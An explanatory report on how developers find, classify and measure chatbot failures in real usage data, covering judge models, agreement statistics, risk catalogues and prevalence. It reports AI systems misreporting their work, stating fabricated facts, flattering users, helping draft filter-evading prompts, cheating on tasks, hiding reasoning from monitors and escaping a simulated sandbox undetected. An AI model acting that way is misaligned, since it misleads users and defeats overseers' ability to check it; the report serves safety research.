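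In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT repeatedly promised a user that it would continue a task in the background, and gave delivery times. After the user had waited for hours and pressed it to hurry, ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the work. The judge could not tell from the first message alone that the promise was false, because a system that could work between messages might make the same promise honestly. It inferred ChatGPT's limitation from the conflict between the promises and the later admission. OpenAI now tracks this failure as "Claims Background Work". Williams and colleagues report that it fell from 16 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to about 8 with GPT-5.4.

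Another user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently gave the location and magnitude of a much weaker earthquake in a different place. The user questioned the answer several times, and each time ChatGPT repeated it and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. It never asked when or where the user had felt the shaking. The judge recognised that the cited sources were out of date and that ChatGPT should have been less certain when the user's account contradicted them. Under the Model Spec, models should consider uncertainty, so Sheahan counts this as a violation.

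Both users could spot the mistake because one had waited for hours and the other had felt the ground shake. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually has no such evidence, and may be satisfied with a confident wrong answer.

Judges that read whole conversations can also find faults that build up slowly. In a third case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to take the next step instead of taking it, until the user told it to stop. A judge that scored one answer at a time might have passed all eight.

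### How the judges performed

Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges: o1, its successor o3, and GPT-5. The test set combined real traffic with conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, and problems were more common in it than in ordinary use. The judges scored the severity of each problem they found from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and Sheahan compared these scores with labels from human experts.

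She also measured precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the judge flags. A standard measure called F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A judge can't get a high F1 by flagging too little or too much. If nine in ten of its flags are correct but it finds only three in ten of the real failures, its F1 is 0.45.

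GPT-5 did best on both F1 and severity, followed by o3 and then o1. The newer judges had higher F1 because their recall was better, so they found failures that the older ones missed. Longer reasoning also improved a judge's severity scores, but by less than using a more capable model did. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where real failures are rarer than in this test.

Sheahan also checked whether the method could recover differences between models that OpenAI already knew about. The judges read conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told which faults to expect. They found that GPT-5's problems more often involved tone, which was less colloquial than GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and dealt better with requests that broke OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty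 and correctness. The reported differences remained statistically significant after Sheahan corrected for the number of comparisons.

These results match OpenAI's release notes and social media posts at the time. They are good evidence that the method detects large differences, but they can't show how many unfamiliar failures it misses. Some of the complaints about tone may also reflect what users were used to, since a person who had talked to GPT-4o for a year might find GPT-5 colder than a newcomer would.

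### Contented users and angry ones

A search that begins with unhappy users can miss harm in conversations that leave users happy. In another of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT kept guaranteeing that the prompts it wrote would get past a content filter it did not control. The prompts failed, the user became frustrated, and the judge flagged ChatGPT's overconfidence. If the prompts had worked, ChatGPT would have helped someone evade a filter, but the user would presumably have been pleased and the search would have missed the conversation.

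The judge also caught the romance-fraud case partly by luck. It flagged the conversation because the begging message described the sender's distress, which looked like a sign that the user was upset. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The judge might not have flagged a scammer who asked ChatGPT to polish a cheerful message.

Measuring mood can also hide serious problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the instructions for a classifier that rates how positive a user's messages are. It must rate only the feelings expressed, not the subject, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" counts as positive. This rule makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which was to compare the tone of a user's first three messages with that of the last three. In a search for failures, though, it could make someone at risk of suicide look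 like a satisfied user.

The same classifier agreed with the existing labels on 92.4% of film reviews but only 67.6% of tweets, where the best published system scored 73.4%. The tweet test is harder partly because it has a neutral category as well as positive and negative. Anthropic found that most disagreements came from different definitions. Its classifier rates the tone of the language, while many of the labels describe the writer's opinion of a subject. Anthropic also excluded conversations with fewer than six user messages from its analysis of changing mood, because they contain too little to compare. A safety team that followed the same rule would miss conversations in which a user received one dangerous answer and left.

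A user may also be unhappy because the model did the right thing. Someone who asks for help stalking a former partner will probably be annoyed by a refusal. Users also get upset for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a bereavement. Sheahan's method allows for this by having the judge decide whether ChatGPT behaved badly, so a bad mood alone does not count as a failure. But the judge has only one transcript, and cannot observe how the same person would have reacted to a different answer.

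A second signal helps to separate these cases. Anthropic had a model label whether Claude resisted or refused anything during a conversation. A team could use that label to pick out the unhappy conversations that contain a refusal, then ask reviewers whether each refusal was justified. To find failures that left users satisfied, the team needs signals that don't depend on mood. The record of tool calls may contain some, such as a tool that returned an error just before the assistant reported success. Each signal will miss some failures.

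### When the judge makes the same mistake

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge models from the GPT-5 series, and Sheahan tested GPT-5 partly on its own answers. A judge that resembles the model it is judging may have learned the same false facts or the same wrong criteria for a good answer, and would then miss the resulting errors. This is a plausible risk, but neither study measured how often it happens.

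Adding another judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If their errors are identical, both will miss the same 20%, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. A team therefore gains more from a judge built by another developer than from a second copy of its own, although the two judges' mistakes may still overlap because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

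A shared blind spot would also invalidate the reasoning behind OpenAI's audit for new failures. If a judge does not classify a behaviour as wrong, it will miss that behaviour however often it appears, so a larger sample will not help.

Judges make other errors because a transcript doesn't always show what happened. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, examined 630 records of attacks on AI agents. The attack success rate according to judge models differed from the rate on real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. These were adversarial cases, and the gap may be much smaller in ordinary conversations. Still, to find out whether an agent deleted a file, a team should check the file system before asking a language model.

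### Human labels and random audits

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label some of the same conversations. For its study of emotional conversations, Anthropic had three people independently label 11 conversations, discuss their disagreements and settle on shared definitions. They then labelled 100 more on their own. Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time for the type of conversation and 89.8% for whether Claude had resisted the user. Users had sent these conversations to Anthropic, for instance as feedback or bug reports, so they were not typical of its traffic.

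High agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is uncommon. If Claude resisted the user in one conversation out of ten, a classifier that labelled every conversation "no" would agree with the human labels 90% of the time but miss every case of resistance. A team checking a classifier for rare failures should therefore collect enough confirmed failures to measure recall, and report precision separately. With only 100 conversations, a figure like 89.8% also has a margin of error of about six points in either direction.

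Human labellers can correct a judge's blind spots only where they don't have the same ones. A labeller reading quickly might miss the same subtle failures that users overlook. Medical or legal answers need labellers who know the subject. It also helps if labellers record their verdicts before they see the judge's, because a fluent explanation of why an answer is fine can sway them.

Labelling flagged conversations measures precision, but it can't reveal what the judge missed. To find those misses, a team has to draw a random sample of the conversations that no signal flagged and examine them as closely as the flagged ones. Anthropic ran a similar check on its categories of emotional conversation. It had Claude decide separately whether each of 116,015 random conversations mattered emotionally to the user. Of those that did, 86% belonged to one of the study's six categories. Anthropic used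 clustering to see what made up the other 14%, and often found requests for medical information, dream interpretation and poetry analysis, all of which it had meant to exclude. Because a model did this labelling too, the check tested the categories more than the model's judgement.

Random audits need to be large. Suppose a team flags 50,000 of a million conversations and confirms 2,000 failures among them. It then audits 1,000 of the 950,000 unflagged conversations and finds two more. That scales up to about 1,900 missed failures, so the search appears to have found roughly half of the total. But with only two cases to extrapolate from, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 230 to 6,900, so the share of all failures found could be between 23% and 90%. An audit of 1,000 conversations would be enough to reveal that a search is missing a common failure, but far too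 small to show that it misses little.

### Failures that only the reasoning reveals

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and the developer can usually read this chain of thought even if the user can't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and answers.

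A judge can detect some failures without seeing the model's chain of thought. The answer alone shows that a chatbot has claimed to own a dog, and the tool record shows that it never ran the search it described. Deception is harder to detect because a lie and an honest mistake can look identical to the user. OpenAI's category "Fabricated Facts" covers answers that present something as true when the chain of thought indicates that it is not. "Has Evaluation Awareness" covers cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. A judge without access to the reasoning cannot apply either definition as written.

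Fabricated Facts was also the most common of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4's real traffic, at 322 cases per 100,000 answers. The measured rate would fall towards zero if a later model stopped writing down its doubts but still gave the same false answers.

Williams and colleagues tested how much less accurate their judges were without the model's chain of thought. They used WildChat conversations to forecast how often GPT-5 models would misbehave in real use, in the categories where the judge normally reads the chain of thought. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 with the chain of thought and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The answer and the tool record may be enough to identify many failures, but an average across categories can hide a large loss of accuracy in the few that depend on intent.

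Visible reasoning also becomes less useful if the model stops writing down what matters. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured some decline in monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026 AISI predicted that oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening,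 "some faster than we anticipated".

One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only those that would take about 6. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also work out a misleading answer without leaving any sign of it in the text a judge reads.

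Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In a third test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

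The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can reason more without writing it down, and that later training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Questioning a model is no substitute for monitoring its reasoning. When AISI looked for cheating, meaning completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means, every model it tested attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their reasoning often did not mention it.

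Teams searching usage data can define failures by outside evidence wherever possible, checking a model's claim about a search against the tool record and a factual statement against a trusted source. They can also run each judge twice on the same conversations, once with access to the model's reasoning and once without, and keep both results for every new model. If the number of lies found only through the reasoning drops sharply while the number of false answers stays the same, the model has probably stopped writing down its doubts.

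## Sorting failures into a catalogue of risk pathways

A search of usage data can produce thousands of short diagnoses, each about a single conversation. The team then has to decide which diagnoses describe the same failure, what qualifies as an instance of it, and how serious it is. These decisions determine what the team can later count and train against, and if they are made carelessly, the counts can be precise but mean very little.

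### From diagnoses to definitions

Researchers often start with open coding, in which they read cases and describe each problem in their own words before any list of categories exists. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which concerns language models that repair software, two annotators open-coded a pilot batch and grouped recurring problems into tentative categories. Annotators then labeled the full set using a written codebook, and pairs of them settled their disagreements. They could give a case more than one label. For tools that worked in steps, they also recorded the step where the decisive mistake occurred, which may come long before any visible problem.

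Two diagnoses probably belong in the same entry if the same evidence would detect both and the same change to the model would fix both. OpenAI's list, which Williams and colleagues describe, separates "Claims Background Work" from "Misrepresenting Work Completion", although both involve false statements about the model's own work. A reviewer who knows that the model cannot work between messages can recognise a false promise of background work immediately, but has to inspect the output to find out whether a supposedly finished task is finished.

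Annotators who already know the categories may force each case into the nearest one. To avoid this, three annotators for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) described what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs before they saw the taxonomy. The researchers then matched these descriptions to the taxonomy's categories to measure its coverage. A description that fits no category suggests that the taxonomy is missing one.

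Each category then needs a definition that settles borderline cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with Claude can harm users, has unusually detailed definitions. The researchers used a model to summarise conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, clustered the summaries, and chose the categories based on the clusters and their own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated examples for a researcher to rate until the model assessed the boundaries as clear.

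One category, "reality distortion", covers cases where the assistant encourages false beliefs. It excludes wrong calculations, role-play and neutral explanations of what conspiracy theorists believe. Using tarot cards to reflect on a decision doesn't count, but telling a user that the cards guarantee a successful investment does. So does stating confidently that a woman is interested in the user, though the assistant may suggest that she might be.

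### Testing whether labellers agree

If two people can't apply a definition in the same way, any rate based on it will depend on who did the labelling. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

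Agreement between labelers is often poor at first. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa in the pilot round was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. After calibration, a human and a language model reached 0.72 on failures taken from research papers and 0.81 on failures from GitHub. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied failures that users had reported with open-source models. Researchers wrote definitions and boundary examples for all 60 categories and discussed 50 practice cases until they agreed, after which their agreement stayed above 0.92. Long discussion can also create shared habits that nobody writes down, so a stricter test is to have a newcomer apply the written entry.

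A judge model may apply a different definition from human annotators, even when the humans agree with each other. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied twelve models solving mathematics problems in eleven languages. The main failure category was "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it. Native speakers and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct (κ = 0.932). Among 142 wrong answers, they agreed on whether the failure was Compositional Collapse in 50.7% of cases, compared with 45.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.09.

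A second group of native speakers labelled the same answers, and the two groups reached a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 cases where both gave a clear verdict, which suggests that the category was not hopelessly vague. Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions that the people had received. On the 106 cases the model could also decide, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The original prompt's broader definition and different format explained most of the gap. All the human labellers had seen the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading, so their agreement shows only that people can apply the category consistently with those instructions.

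A single agreement figure for a whole catalogue can hide low agreement on individual entries. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of compressed language models, two people agreed closely on the categories (κ = 0.906). On a separate sample of 600 outputs, agreement between two judge models ranged from 82% for the clearest kind of failure to 0% for "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error spreads unnoticed through the reasoning. A team should report agreement for each entry and withhold failure rates for entries where agreement is too low.

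Catalogues should also allow several labels per conversation. Half of the failures in Beesetty's data showed evidence of more than one category, but the software kept only the first match. Compositional Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order in which the software checked the categories. Swapping two of the checks changed which category was most common in eleven of the twelve models.

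### An entry for the Excel macro

A useful entry includes the whole risk pathway, how to measure it, and who is responsible for it. The table shows what an entry might look like for the ChatGPT user who lost data to an Excel macro. The pathway comes from Sheahan, but the measurement and the owner are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | A user asks for code that will change or delete existing data. |
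| Trigger | The request has a milder and a more destructive reading. Here, the macro could clear cells in certain columns or remove whole rows. |
| Model behaviour | The model assumes the destructive reading and supplies code with no confirmation step or backup. |
| Harm | The user runs the code and loses data. In this case the user reported losing all of it. |
| Severity | Minor as a breach of the Model Spec, but potentially serious for the user. |
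| Prevalence | Not yet measured; one known case. |
| Measurement | A judge checks whether the request was ambiguous, whether the code deletes or overwrites anything, and whether the model asked, stated its assumption or included a backup. A tester runs a sample of the code on copies of spreadsheets. |
| Owner | The team responsible for how the model writes code. |

The hardest choice is how broad to make the entry. An entry limited to Excel would miss a database command that deletes the wrong records, which an agent could run before the user had seen it. But an entry for every unstated assumption would fill up with harmless cases, such as a model choosing a font without asking. An entry that combines ambiguity with irreversible loss is specific enough to guide training and still covers cases nobody has seen yet.

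The measurement must not depend on a user complaining, although OpenAI's judge relied on a complaint here. If the team counted only cases with complaints, the measured rate would fall whenever users stopped reporting their losses.

Linking the entry to the opposite failure also helps. OpenAI tracks "Confirmation Hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation instead of completing the task. Williams and colleagues measured it at 45 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 and about 18 with GPT-5.4. Training a model to check before it deletes anything could raise this rate again, and a team that watched only the macro entry would count the result as a success.

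The two severity ratings in the table differ because one rates the rule violation and the other rates the harm to the user. The Model Spec tells models to "consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", and Sheahan regards this case as a minor violation, but it may have been a disaster for the person who lost the spreadsheet. A catalogue that ranks failures only by how clearly they break a rule can therefore put serious harms near the bottom.

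### A catalogue built around harm to users

"Who's in Charge?", by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, starts by defining the harm: a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it than they really do, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

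A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They also recorded four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. The sample contained about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the severe level:

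| Scale | What "severe" means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying) | The user is in an acute crisis or has severely impaired judgement | 1 in 300 |
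| Attachment (amplifying) | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying) | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (amplifying) | The user submits to the AI as a ruler or divine being | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild distortion was far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic might count as mild reality distortion, and validating a questionable belief as moderate. The rating also depends on what is at stake, how confident Claude sounds, how often the behaviour recurs and whether the user pushes back, so one overconfident medical claim can count as moderate.

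The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe distortion potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (roughly 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of usage. Distortion was generally more common where the amplifying factors were stronger. This is a correlation, but it suggests which situations a catalogue entry should mention.

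In the clusters of conversations, reality distortion came mostly from sycophantic agreement, and outright invention was rare. Claude told users with elaborate theories of persecution that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In value judgement distortion, it labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users whether to leave them. In action distortion, it wrote complete messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending them and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

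The researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or otherwise inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They found no such signs for value judgements. These rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers can detect a case only if the user reveals the result in the same conversation, and users may never recognise the distortion.

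The team also applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. People who click these buttons aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Even so, the result gives developers another reason not to treat approval as a sign that a conversation went well.

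The share of these rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was newer models, different users or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems.

They also tested a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer and can then provide the reward signal in post-training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then picked the answer it rated highest from groups of different sizes. Picking from a larger group imitates stronger training pressure because the winner has to beat more alternatives. The share of disempowering answers among the winners barely changed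 as the groups grew. On these prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it. However, the judge that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

The severity ratings are less reliable than the study's size suggests. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Without a second human labeller, we also can't tell how closely two people would agree. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

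Reading the clusters exposed a further error. Some conversations under authority projection showed the reverse, with users who made Claude address them as "Master".

The main difficulty for developers is that several of the catalogue's levels describe the user's behaviour. Severe action distortion, for instance, means a user outsources many decisions, which training cannot directly change. The clusters help fill in the rest of the pathway. For example, a person whose relationship is in trouble (the situation) asks whether a partner's behaviour is manipulative (the trigger). Claude declares the partner abusive after hearing one side (the model behaviour), and the person ends the relationship on that basis (the harm). A developer can train a model to respond differently at the third step. Anthropic expects that reducing sycophancy will help but not be enough, because users often seek out these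 answers.

### Categories from policy and categories from data

Of the 20 categories OpenAI tracks, eleven cover disallowed content and sensitive conversations, including hate, extremism, self-harm and emotional reliance. These eleven follow the categories in OpenAI's system cards. The other nine concern how the model behaves, such as lying about its tools, concealing uncertainty or claiming to have experiences in the physical world. OpenAI added at least one of these nine, calculator hacking, because it found the behavior in real traffic.

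The behavioural categories account for most of the recorded failures. In Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4, the rates for these categories add up to about 1,130 per 100,000 answers, compared with about 310 for the other eleven, although one answer may count under several categories. These totals don't measure severity, and sexual content involving minors is far worse than a false claim to have finished a task. A catalogue derived from policy ensures that a company keeps measuring severe harms even when they are rare.

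The list is limited to what somebody thought to prohibit or track. None of the 20 categories clearly covers the Excel case, and sycophancy is missing too, although OpenAI has measured it separately since GPT-5. OpenAI's audits of real traffic are meant to reveal gaps in the list.

A catalogue can also come entirely from data. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) built one from recordings of robots and cars. A model that can interpret images examined the moments before and after each failure and proposed a cause. A language model then sorted these causes into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merged the lists into one. It assigned each failure to the categories that fitted and set aside any that matched none, for use in revising the catalogue later.

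The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated videos of a robot failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight failure modes. The merged list covered all eight, for a coverage score of 1.0. Lists from a single set of instructions averaged 0.90, and a standard topic-clustering program, with a language model to name its clusters, scored 0.875. The program's categories, such as "Robot planning failures", "Robot task failures" and "Flawed robot plans", combined missing steps, wrong actions and actions in the wrong order. Such labels are of little use to an engineer, because each of these problems may need a different repair.

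Gupta and colleagues also tested whether their categories helped to improve a robot that navigated simulated offices. The robot kept colliding with hazards such as thin objects and featureless walls. Training it on 40,000 more samples from places with these hazards reduced its failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%.

This is direct evidence that a catalogue can make training more efficient, but the conditions were favourable. A collision is easy to recognise and happens at a definite moment, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot gave bad advice. The proposed causes were also often wrong. As scored by a judge model, they matched the experts' explanations in 76% of the simulated kitchen failures and 57% of those involving a real robot. The researchers add that there is no single correct taxonomy, and that different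 methods may reveal different patterns in the same logs.

### Deciding what to fix first

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to set priorities. The method dates from a US military procedure of 1949 and later spread through aerospace and car manufacturing. A team examines each part of a system, lists the ways it could fail, and records the causes and effects of each failure. Because the analysis starts from the design, it can include failures that have never happened, which usage data cannot show.

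In the classic version, the team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (*S*) measures how bad the effects would be, occurrence (*O*) how often the failure happens, and detection (*D*) how likely existing checks are to miss it, with 10 meaning that they almost certainly will. The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*.

Suppose a team scores the Excel failure 7 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detection, since the transcript may look fine unless the user complains. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number of 126. The team then scores ChatGPT's tendency to end message after message with an offer to do the next step. This gets 2 for severity because it is only annoying, 9 for occurrence because it is very common, and 7 for detection because judges that read one answer at a time tend to miss it. The result is also 126, so the formula gives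 losing someone's work the same priority as annoying them.

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If each step on the occurrence scale stands for a tenfold increase in frequency, going from 2 to 4 doubles the risk priority number, although the failure becomes 100 times as common.

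The ranking can even depend on how the team numbers the levels. For example, suppose two failures have equal detection scores. One has severity 2 and occurrence 4, so its severity and occurrence scores multiply to 8, while the other scores 3 on both, for a product of 9. If the team renumbers the top occurrence level from 4 to 5, the first product rises to 10 and the ranking reverses, although neither the failures nor the order of the levels has changed. In 2019, American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores and gives most weight to severity.

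Developers with usage data can replace the occurrence score with the failure's estimated prevalence, and the detection score with the share of real cases that the judge misses. Severity remains a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to sort entries by severity first and compare frequencies only within a severity level. The miss rate is worth recording in the catalogue even if developers don't multiply the scores together, because a low measured failure rate is not reassuring when the judge misses most cases.

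### Symptoms, causes and changing definitions

Many labels describe what a reviewer saw but not what caused it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* lists 33 user-observable symptoms separately from 27 technical root causes. The same distinction matters for chatbots. A model may give a false answer because it relied on an outdated web page or because it invented a fact, and better search results would help only in the first case.

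Beesetty found an example of a misleading label. One mathematics problem concerned a man whose dogs each had 13 puppies with spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The official answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. All twelve models scored zero on the affected problems in both languages. The judge labelled 27 of the 32 wrong answers that people also reviewed as Compositional Collapse, while the two groups of native speakers gave that label to only 4 and 8. A developer who trusted the judge might have tried to train the models to reason more carefully instead of correcting the translation.

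The catalogue should therefore list a judge's explanation as a hypothesis until someone tests it. For the Excel entry, a team could rewrite the request to ask clearly for certain cells to be emptied, then run it many times. If the model still removes whole rows, ambiguity was not the cause, or at least not the only one.

Definitions also change as a team learns more, and this can look like a change in the model. In Beesetty's experiment, the judge found Compositional Collapse in 66% of wrong answers with its original instructions, and in 44% of a slightly smaller set with the human instructions. A developer that revised its instructions this way between two releases might report that the failure had become a third less common.

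OpenAI's judges changed after the original GPT-5 system card, so Williams and colleagues recalculated the GPT-5 scores on difficult prompts before comparing them with those of later models. In deployment simulation, the team gives the judges the same instructions before and after release.

A single version number should cover the definition, the judge model and its instructions, since a change to any of them can alter the measured rate. When one changes, the team can run the old and new versions on the same conversations and publish both results. The team should also record when it splits or merges entries, so that nobody assumes a failure has stopped occurring just because its category is gone.

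Retention limits restrict how far back a team can apply a new definition, so Sharma and colleagues used feedback data for their historical analysis. A team that expects to revise its definitions needs a fixed set of labelled examples that it has permission to keep, or invented examples that reproduce the same failures.

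## Estimating how often each failure happens

The catalogue entry for the Excel macro lists its prevalence as "not yet measured". To measure it, a team runs a judge over a sample of traffic and divides the number of failures it finds by the number of items examined. The resulting rate depends heavily on whether the items are messages, conversations or people. When a failure is rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

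### Messages, conversations and people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which accompanied an update to how GPT-5 handles such conversations, gives two estimates for possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show these signs, and so do 0.01% of messages. Both figures can be right, because a person counts once however many of their messages show signs, and most of their other messages don't. The two are related as follows:

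share of messages = share of users × (messages with signs per affected user / messages per user overall).

If the average user sends 20 messages a week, OpenAI's figures imply that an affected user sends about three that show signs. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million weekly users, so a report could present the same finding as one message in 10,000 or as more than half a million people.

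The share of users affected also needs a time period. If 0.07% of users show signs each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week. A team can tell these cases apart only by following accounts over time, which privacy rules may prevent.

OpenAI's two suicide-related estimates use different units and different definitions. The company estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second definition is broader, so the ratio between the two figures does not isolate the effect of counting messages instead of users.

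All these figures describe users' situations, and a model may respond well in all of them. Williams and colleagues measured a related failure, in which the model reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, at 5.2 per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4. That figure and OpenAI's 10 messages per 100,000 come from different months, models, definitions and samples, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable failure rate. To measure how often a model fails in a given situation, a team has to label both the situation and the failure in the same conversations.

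The best unit for counting failures depends on how the harm happens. One bad macro can destroy a spreadsheet, so it makes sense to count answers. Emotional reliance builds over weeks, so it makes more sense to count people. Conversations are a less stable unit, because one person may continue the same chat for months while another starts a new one for every question.

Social media companies face the same choice about what to count. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest counts views of forbidden content rather than forbidden posts, since a post may have millions of views or none. They also propose measuring "user reach", the share of daily users who saw any forbidden content, but this would require sampling users first and then views for each user.

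### Why most flags for a rare failure are wrong

Suppose a failure occurs in 1 message in 10,000, and a judge examines a million messages. The judge catches 99% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The judge classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly, yet only 99 of the roughly 1,100 messages it flags are real failures, a precision of 9%. A team that used the share of flagged messages as the failure rate would report 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. OpenAI compares its own difficulty to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

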